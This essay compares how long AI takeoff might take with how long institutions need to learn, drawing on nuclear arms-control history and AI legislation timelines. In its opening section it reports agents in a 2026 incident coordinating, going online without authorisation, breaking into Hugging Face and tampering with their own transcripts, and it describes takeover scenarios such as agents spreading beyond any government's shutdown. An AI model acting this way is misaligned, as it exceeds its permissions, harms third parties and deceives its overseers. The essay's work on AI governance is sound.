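# Whether fast AI takeoff leaves time for institutions to learn

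## What does the question compare?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. If a system in 2030 can do the work of a good engineer, and its successors in 2032 outperform every research institute on Earth, takeoff will have lasted about two years. Researchers have long disagreed about how long takeoff would last, mainly because a short one would make it harder for people to keep such systems under control.

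The length of a takeoff also matters because governments, regulators and companies learn much of what they know by finding out why something failed and, some time later, changing the rules. Governments learned to live with nuclear weapons in roughly this way, over about two decades of crises and agreements, and some people expect AI to leave time for similar learning. Others think AI systems that improve their own software could go from dangerous to unstoppable within months.

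### Two lengths of time

The question compares the response window with the time institutions need to learn. The response window is the time between the first dangerous capability and decisive capability.

First dangerous capability is the earliest point at which an AI system could cause serious harm that society would still survive and could learn from. One candidate is the 2026 Hugging Face incident, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents tests of hacking skill, which each agent was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

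Decisive capability is the point at which existing institutions could no longer stop or correct an AI system, or whoever controls it. This would happen if a network of AI agents spread across so many computers that no government could shut it down, or if a state used AI to turn a modest military lead into an overwhelming one. Chan and colleagues also raise the second possibility.

Institutional learning is a lasting change in rules, organisations or shared beliefs that results from experience. An example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Hearings after an accident count as learning only if they lead to such a change.

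A little notation helps. Let W be the response window, D the delay before institutions recognise what they are facing, and L the time from recognition to a lasting change. Learning from experience can work only if

W > D + L.

Suppose institutions take six months to recognise a danger and another three years to get a rule in force. If they have only two years to act, the rule arrives eighteen months late. Halving the three years would get the rule in force just as the time runs out. This assumes that the first rule works. If it fails, institutions will need more time to try again.

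Both ends of the window are hard to date. People will disagree about which incident showed the first dangerous capability, and they may recognise decisive capability only afterwards, if at all. The comparison is still useful when the two lengths of time differ by years.

### Bostrom's classes of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He counted from human-level machine intelligence to machines radically more intelligent than people:

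- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

In her reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace noted that the speed of takeoff affects which responses are feasible. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely because he expected that once AI reached human level, more effort would go into it and further improvement would probably become easier. Grace laid out his argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held.

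Whether institutions have time to act is almost clear for fast and slow takeoffs. No legislature can do much in minutes or days, and even a slowly negotiated treaty has a chance over several decades. Moderate takeoff could last three months or eight years, so predicting one leaves open whether a parliament could pass a law before it ends. Much of the present dispute concerns takeoffs in this class. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less", which is moderate on Bostrom's scale unless it shrinks to days.

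Bostrom's interval also has different endpoints from the response window. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that systems short of general human-level ability could already pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. In that case the response window opens before takeoff begins, possibly years before. It could also close before takeoff ends, if superhuman skill in one field, such as hacking, were enough to overwhelm everyone else. A short takeoff therefore does not by itself prove that the window is short, although it leaves little time in the later part of the window, when AI is most dangerous.

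### Continuous, fast and visible

Discussions of takeoff often fail to distinguish whether AI progress is continuous, whether it is fast, and whether people outside the laboratories can see it. Each of these properties affects a different part of the comparison.

In a continuous takeoff, capabilities grow without sudden jumps, and each level follows a slightly weaker one. Image generators improved this way, going from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, with each project improving modestly on the last. Those small steps still added up quickly by the standards of most institutions, which would consider four years a short time. But in a continuous takeoff, a dangerous system that hides its mistakes probably comes after a weaker one that hides them badly, so engineers and regulators can practise on the weaker one.

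Continuous progress doesn't guarantee any minimum amount of calendar time. Suppose the first systems able to do most important work take 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and systems far beyond human ability take 10³⁴. Developers could build every intermediate model, with no jump in capability. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, in a figure Sarma and colleagues cite, that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would get from the first systems to the second in nine or ten months.

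Many writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, which confuses smoothness with speed. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the blogger Raemon argued that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps develop more AI throughout, whereas a sharp jump would tend to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon expected policymakers who met the word "slow" to conclude that they had more time. That seems a fair worry, because a minister who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff will not think it could take only nine months.

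People also dispute how much continuity helps those living through it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, that progress may look gradual in retrospect to somebody who knows which quantity to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Weaker predecessors are a warning only to people who are measuring the right thing and have access to the measurements.

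Institutions often lack access to the most capable AI systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not intend to release that model for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, presents this as normal practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this leaves regulators uninformed. Once a company releases a system, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A system that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear facilities, where the regulator has on-site inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data.

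California's SB 53 now requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Kwon and Casper, these summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying evaluation data, and come with no mechanism for independent checking. Developers would submit two of them during a six-month response window.

Companies sometimes disclose more than they must. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and that the company published detailed test results and news of a marked leap in hacking ability before releasing the model. It is hard to know whether that openness would survive a closer race. In the interviews with AI researchers for *AI Researchers'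 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people clearly addressed what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half of them expected the laboratories to keep such models internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. One participant said a company could keep its strongest model to itself and use it to train cheaper models for sale. The group is small, but its expectations fit the commercial incentive, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while rivals lack it.

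D grows when outsiders are slow to learn what AI developers have built. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. A six-month delay before outsiders learn of a dangerous capability uses up a tenth of a five-year window and all of a six-month one.

### Laboratories and the wider economy

Forecasts of what AI can do in a laboratory and forecasts of its spread through the economy can be decades apart without contradicting each other. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is then built into products and workflows; and eventually it measurably affects productivity, jobs or relations between states.

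The later stages can take a long time. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

Some definitions of takeoff nevertheless use economic growth. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano alongside Bostrom's classes. Christiano would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. Statisticians could check this definition, but AI's growth may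 show up late in total output. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part started at a thousandth of output and doubled every year while the rest stood still, the whole economy would be only about 6 percent larger after six years, but would have doubled after ten. Anyone watching only the total would see very little change for most of the decade.

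The response window may depend only on the growth in capability inside laboratories. A model that can break into other companies' systems can do so from the laboratory that trained it, before it has any customers. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, also doesn't depend on whether hospitals and insurers have adopted AI. If both the first dangerous capability and the decisive one can appear inside a handful of companies, the decades that economists expect AI to take to spread through the economy add nothing to the time available. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to tie safety and security measures to capability, and to let labour and education policy follow the economic effects.

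Fast AI progress may not lead quickly to decisive power, because some routes to it depend on the physical world. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman systems might have to wait for experiments, supply chains of specialised materials and regulatory approval. If nobody can gain a decisive advantage without new factories or weapons, these delays give institutions more time to learn. Diffusion could also help preserve checks on power, since a lead matters less when many others have nearly the same technology. But slow diffusion can also delay a response, because voters and legislators notice what affects jobs and prices and have little reason to act on a capability that has not yet affected either.

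### The argument from nuclear weapons

Optimists cite nuclear weapons, which arrived before there were any agreed rules for living with them. Frightening crises followed, and governments learned from them and set up hotlines, test bans and treaties. Civilisation survived in the meantime. Optimists argue that if societies could manage this with a technology that could destroy cities, they can probably do so with AI, and that it would be a mistake to demand a complete set of rules before anyone knows what the problems look like. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value here because human-level AI would be unprecedented. That is a good reason not to infer a timeline for AI from the nuclear record, but it is a weaker objection to the underlying claim that people correct dangerous technologies after seeing them go wrong.

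Institutions can learn from early failures only if those failures are survivable. A continuous takeoff makes this more likely, since the first systems to fail badly would be only slightly stronger than ones people already knew how to handle. If capability jumps, the first serious failure could come from a system that people can no longer correct, so the developer would have to get the technical details right beforehand. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes for them to build the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

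A society also needs time to act on the failures. It could survive a dozen incidents like the one at Hugging Face, understand them all, and still have no binding rule in force when decisive capability arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and his co-author expect AI that can accelerate research to drive a century of technological progress in a few years, raising decisions that are hard to reverse "in rapid succession". The next decision could then have to be made before anyone had understood the results of the last. Chan and colleagues think that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

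## How did institutions learn to manage nuclear weapons, and what made that possible?

Governments tried to write rules for nuclear weapons before they had much experience of them. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. Eleven months later Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations atomic energy talks, proposed an international authority that would own or control every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. Under the Baruch Plan the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls worked, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme of his own two weeks after Hiroshima. The talks failed, and the agreements that lasted came much later.

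| Event | Date | Since first test | Since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | 16 July 1945 | – | – |
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | 11 months | 11 months |
| First Soviet test | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 3 years 2 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 29 July 1957 | 12 years | 7 years 11 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 16–28 October 1962 | 17 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months |
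| Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 | 17 years 11 months | 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed | 5 August 1963 | 18 years 1 month | 46 days |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty signed | 1 July 1968 | 23 years | 4 years 11 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty signed | 26 May 1972 | 26 years 10 months | 2 years 3 months |

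The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, grew out of a speech President Eisenhower gave in December 1953. The agency had no power over the weapons the superpowers already held.

The hotline was a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. On the last day, the Soviet government broadcast its acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

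The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

The superpowers went almost eighteen years before they signed an agreement that changed how they handled their own weapons, unless one counts the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear weapons out of a continent that had none. They then signed two in seven weeks. Using this record to estimate L, the time from recognising a danger to a lasting change, requires deciding when governments recognised the danger. One could defend any date from 1945 to October 1962.

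### How fast the danger grew

Governments had those eighteen years partly because there were so few bombs at the start.

| Warheads | 1945 | 1950 | 1962 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 299 | 25,540 | 31,255 (1967) |
| Soviet Union | 0 | 5 | 3,322 | about 40,000 (mid-1980s) |

The American numbers for 1962 and 1967 are official counts from NNSA, the agency that maintains the country's warheads. For the early American numbers, *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives 2 and 299. Older estimates in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, were 6 and 369. The Soviet numbers are all outsiders' estimates, and those for 1950 and 1962 come from CNDP. For the Soviet peak, Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives 38,582 in 1985, and the data-graphics site Voronoi gives slightly over 40,000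 in the mid-1980s. The world total reached about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

Between 1950 and 1962, the American nuclear stockpile doubled about every 22 months and the Soviet one about every 15 months. Even at that rate, the Soviet Union took twelve years to go from five bombs to a few thousand, which is more than nine doublings.

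The weapons and the means of delivery also changed in stages. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device roughly 700 times as powerful. At the end of the decade the United States and the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles that could reach another continent in half an hour, a trip that had taken bombers most of a day.

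Decisive capability has no exact nuclear counterpart, since neither superpower ever got beyond the other's reach. The closest equivalent is probably the point at which a war would have left no working governments to learn from it. A nuclear war in 1950 would have killed enormous numbers of people, but the Soviet Union had five bombs and poor means of delivering them to America. By the early 1960s, a full exchange could have destroyed both societies. On that rough reading, the nuclear response window lasted about fifteen years, and the hotline and the test ban arrived just after it closed. This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that governments learned in time, because they learned some of the most important things after the point where a mistake could have been final.

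Governments could at least see what their rivals were doing. American intelligence had thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so their test in 1949 came as a shock. But an American aircraft picked up debris from the test within days, and President Truman told the public less than four weeks after it took place. Outsiders waited much longer to learn what OpenAI had built in GPT-4.

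There were also few governments to persuade. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculate that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built 97 percent of the more than 125,000 warheads produced since 1945.

The same count is also a reason not to overstate what the treaties achieved. The American stockpile kept growing for four years after the test ban, and the Soviet one for more than two decades. SALT I froze the number of launchers, but both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the great majority of the reduction since 1986 came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Governments had learned to avoid some causes of unintended war well before then, while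 they were still preparing to fight.

### What governments learned

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who also worked on nuclear policy in the American government, made the best-known attempt to say what the superpowers had learned. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, looked at five areas:

- the destructive power of the weapons;
- the problem of keeping control of them;
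- their spread to other states;
- the stability of the arms race;
- the structure of the forces meant to deter an attack.

He found more learning in some areas than in others. He also thought that learning and agreed rules contributed to each other. Officials who came to share an idea could write it into an agreement, and working under that agreement then affected what they learned next.

Nye separated simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose better means to the same end. In complex learning, it sees that its aims conflict and changes its priorities. The political scientist Ernst Haas called the lesser kind of change adaptation. Bar-Siman-Tov's *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution* explains that an actor adapts when it changes its behaviour without questioning its beliefs about cause and effect.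 For example, a general who loses a battle and buys better tanks has adapted, but he has learned something more if he concludes that the war cannot make his country safer.

Missile defence shows how hard it can be to identify complex learning. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Kosygin did not accept this, because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, a decision consistent with two explanations. Soviet leaders may have come to accept McNamara's argument, which would be complex learning because they gave up protecting their territory after seeing that the attempt would make them less safe. Or they may simply have feared that American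 defences would turn out better than theirs, and limited the competition for the old reasons.

Jack Levy was wary of inferring learning from a change of policy. He defined learning as a change in beliefs, in confidence in those beliefs, or in skills and procedures, that results from observing and interpreting experience. Bar-Siman-Tov sets out Levy's four steps from experience to a new policy. First, leaders interpret what happened and change their minds. Second, they conclude that their aims now require a different policy. Third, they overcome the obstacles to that policy and build a consensus. Fourth, political institutions mobilise enough support to carry it out. The process can stop at any step, and many policies change without anyone having learned anything. In the notation used earlier, D covers roughly the first step and L the other three. Crises may greatly shorten D, but it is less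 clear that they shorten the later part of L, where somebody has to write a text that others will sign.

People also learned different things from the same facts. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, distinguishes factual learning, about what the weapons physically do, from inferential learning, about what policy should follow. Someone who knows what a hydrogen bomb does to a city may want to abolish such bombs, arrange forces so that nobody gains by striking first, or build more bombs than the enemy. Knopf argues that stability depends on leaders of rival states drawing similar inferences, and that they don't do so automatically.

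Nye describes two Soviet army officers who both knew what nuclear weapons could do but drew different conclusions. In 1965, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, General Talenskii wrote that it was a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

The missile crisis produced conflicting lessons. Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more willing to negotiate. But a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet arsenal grew about sixfold by 1975. Many Americans concluded that firmness had worked. They did not know that Kennedy had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, because his advisers kept that part of the settlement secret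 for years. Institutional learning can therefore make policy worse. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) observes that lessons from history often influence policy far more than the evidence warrants, and that mistaken learning is an important source of policy change.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye quotes, thought early American restraint may have owed more to the moral and public-relations worries of officials in Washington than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis was right, a norm limited the danger while strategists were still working out their theories.

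The political scientist Dan Reiter proposed in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) that governments tend to learn only from high-impact events, such as large wars and depressions, and that they draw simple lessons from them. He tested this on the alliances that small powers chose in the twentieth century. The theory is discouraging for dangerous technologies, because we might not survive an event large enough for governments to learn from.

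Levy cites two other writers who hoped that people could learn from small failures. Aaron Wildavsky thought that small-scale trial and error gives people the skills to handle unknown risks. Sam Sitkin proposed that organisations deliberately accept small losses to learn from them. Levy adds that managers can do this more easily than statesmen who face threats to national security.

The missile crisis affected leaders as much as a very large event would, but it killed very few people. Governments can't arrange for such a crisis, and they can fail to learn from a lesser one. Eighteen months earlier, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had embarrassed the same American government. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the government did not learn more from that failure because subordinates risked their careers by telling the truth.

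The deepest change in Soviet thinking came later still. Khrushchev often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, but in the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev said that security between the two powers could only be mutual. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes his commitment to arms control as less tactical and more strategic than his predecessors'. If Gorbachev's view is the standard for complex learning, the Soviet leadership took about forty years to reach it.

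### The test ban was nearly ready before the crisis

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty a little over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The treaty looks like the best nuclear example of quick learning after a fright, but the three governments had already been working on a ban for years.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within five weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing, and protests spread in the following years. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas. According to Knopf, pressure from protesters at home and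 abroad convinced the administration that it would have to put a test ban first. Knopf also found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to study how monitoring stations could detect secret nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal negotiations on 31 October and soon stopped testing while they talked. They disagreed mainly over inspection. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

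Eisenhower suggested a way around this in April 1959. The powers could ban tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and leave underground tests for later. Khrushchev refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, the Americans and the British proposed a complete draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet delegates rejected that too. Khrushchev accepted essentially the same bargain in July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow.

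L therefore depends heavily on the starting date. The 1963 signing came nine months after the end of the missile crisis, four years and nine months after negotiations opened, and nine years and five months after the Bikini test. The longest of these intervals is about twelve times the shortest.

Preparation explains a good deal of that speed. Diplomats could not have worked out the science of detection, discovered which kinds of test needed no inspectors, and agreed a text in ten days. But preparation doesn't explain everything, because the draft had already been proposed in August 1962 and had not led to an agreement. The obvious change after that was the crisis, and both leaders raised a test ban in the letters they exchanged as it ended.

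Even then they spent the winter haggling over inspections for a complete ban. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, and the Americans would not go below seven. By the summer, the Soviet leadership was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. Both superpowers had just finished very large series of tests, so they had less to lose from a pause than a year earlier. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* shows 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year.

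The same leaders also wanted a complete test ban in the same months after the crisis, but nobody had solved the inspection problem. States did not sign a comprehensive treaty until September 1996, thirty-three years after the partial ban, and it has never entered into force. This is only one pair of cases, and the military services also had more to lose from a complete ban. Still, it suggests that the crisis made leaders willing to finish an agreement whose hardest problem had already been solved or removed, and did much less for one whose hardest problem remained.

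The hotline fits the same pattern. An American disarmament proposal had already suggested better communications between Washington and Moscow in April 1962, and the hotline used ordinary teletype. The United Nations had endorsed the principle behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a 1961 resolution, but governments still had to settle who would inspect whom and what states would get in return for giving up the bomb. They signed the treaty five years and eight months after the missile crisis.

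### How much was luck?

The main objection to taking comfort from this history is that humanity may have survived by luck. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain was ready to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Our World in Data counts about a dozen times since the Second World War when nuclear weapons came close to being used. If avoiding nuclear war depended on one officer's temperament, it is hard to credit institutions for it.

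A small calculation shows how little survival proves. Suppose there were twelve close calls, and each had an independent probability q of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − q)¹².

If q, the chance that each episode would start a war, was 5 percent, the chance of getting through all of them without war was 54 percent. If q was 10 percent, it was 28 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the episodes were harmless or that q was 10 percent should therefore favour the harmless view by about 3.5 to 1. That is some evidence, but few people would risk a civilisation on it. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even.

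The best reply is that what people did after particular scares is evidence of learning even if survival was unlikely. Letters between Washington and Moscow took half a day to arrive, so the two governments installed a faster link. Engineers fitted weapons with coded locks because officials worried that a soldier or a thief might set one off without orders. American and Soviet warships kept manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and in 1972 the two navies agreed rules to prevent collisions. Each measure dealt with an identifiable way a war could start by mistake, and each would have been worth having whether or not the previous decade had been lucky. On this view, governments were lucky to have the extra time, and they used some of it to make an accidental war less likely.

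This seems right, and it supports the claim that institutions can learn about a dangerous technology while living with it. But the optimists' question is broader, and this evidence doesn't show that the risk in the meantime was acceptable. Someone could accept every example in the last paragraph and still think the world had only about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war in 1962. No one can cleanly separate the causes, either. Lebow warns in *History, Learning, and International Relations* that major events have many interacting causes, while the lessons people take from them emphasise one.

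The objection from luck is weaker for the first years, when the American and Soviet governments knew least about nuclear weapons but also had the fewest. In 1950 a misjudgement could have destroyed several cities, or many more on the Soviet side, but most of humanity would have survived to learn from it. By 1962 the two governments had almost 29,000 warheads between them and needed far more luck in each crisis.

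## How long do laws and treaties take, ordinarily and after a shock?

As with the test ban, the time a law takes depends on where one starts counting, so it helps to divide the cycle into four stages:

1. Recognising the problem lasts from the first serious harm, or clear evidence of a danger, until a government or international body accepts that it needs a new rule.
2. Agreeing on a response lasts until there is a formal text, such as a bill or a treaty draft that negotiators accept.
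3. Enacting it lasts until signature or adoption.
4. Bringing it into force lasts until people have to comply.

In the notation used earlier, the first stage is D and the other three add up to L. The table gives the length of each stage in months.

| Case | Recognising | Agreeing | Enacting | Into force | Last three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | unclear | 14 | 38 | 8–50 | 60–102 |
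| California's SB 53 | unclear | 11 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | unclear | unclear | 10 | 12 | at least 22 |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | 633 | 47 | 9 | 46 | 102 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1 | 509 | under 1 | over 362 | over 871 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Oil Pollution Act | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0–292 | 17–309 |
| Dodd-Frank Act (Volcker Rule) | 0 | 9 | 13 | 60 | 82 |
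| Early Notification Convention | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 65 | 33 | 3 | 25 | 61 |

A range means that some duties applied long before others. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and some of the starting dates are debatable. For example, the AI Act's count begins with the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, but the Commission had published an AI strategy two years earlier. Even so, if one counts to the date the last duties applied, enactment is the longest stage only for the PATRIOT Act. Most of the time goes into agreeing on a text and then getting people to comply with it.

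### Laws in ordinary times

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, completed 415 laws under the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure between 2019 and 2024. These took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding urgent laws, according to the Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Laws that the two bodies agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months, and those that needed a second reading took 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The averages for the previous five years were almost the same.

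These averages understate the wait. They leave out the years before a proposal and the years between signature and compliance, and they cover only laws that passed. When the term ended, about 120 proposals were still unfinished, and the Commission had withdrawn another 43. Negotiators had twice reached a deal on a 2016 proposal to coordinate social security benefits, but the member governments rejected it both times.

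The AI Act passed at first reading, but it took 38 months, more than twice the average for such laws. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

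The rules for high-risk systems were then delayed. Companies can show they comply by following official technical standards, which the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and the new one in August. The first standard came out in October 2026, after legislators had postponed the rules. According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply to systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement from December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal.

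The postponement went through much faster than the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date it took effect as 27 July 2026, just over eight months later and six days before the old deadline. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had warned that the Act would be difficult to amend. The dates were not, but the warning may yet prove right about the substance. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that Brussels had only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the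 same complaint.

American states have moved faster. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and companies had until January 2027 to comply.

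Both laws took about two years at most from the first bill to compliance, partly because they require much less than the AI Act does. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans of some kind. A law that requires companies to keep doing roughly what they already do can take effect quickly, but it will not constrain them much.

Until a new law passes, old laws apply, whether or not they suit the problem. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, cite a 2024 study of deepfakes on American social media. Platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law covered the first and not the second. Deepfakes appeared in late 2017, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, and gave them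 until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure.

### Treaties

A treaty normally enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* compares 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took a median of 3.6 years from agreement to entry into force, and the 21 on other subjects took 1.9 years. The means were higher, at 4.1 and 3.4 years, because a few treaties took a very long time. The intellectual property treaties were slower even though they typically needed only 5 ratifications, compared with 20 for the others. Governments apparently ratify quickly when they want a treaty enough, and the number of ratifications required matters less than whether any particular state can block it.

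The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years because it needs ratification by all 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The American Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

But in the quarter-century after 1998, only North Korea exploded a nuclear device. Governments largely followed the test ban even though it did not legally bind them, and an international network of sensors, set up under the treaty, monitored for violations. Dating institutional learning by a treaty's entry into force would miss this compliance and monitoring. However, any of those governments could have resumed testing without breaking the treaty.

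Ratification has become faster in at least one field, environmental protection. American University's *A Beginner's Guide to Environmental Agreements* reports that two conservation treaties from the 1970s took 16 years to pass 100 ratifications. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took five, and the Paris Agreement had 121 in its first year. However, Kyoto, which set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions, took more than seven years to enter into force because enough large emitters had to join first. The Paris Agreement was ratified faster, but it lets each country choose its own target.

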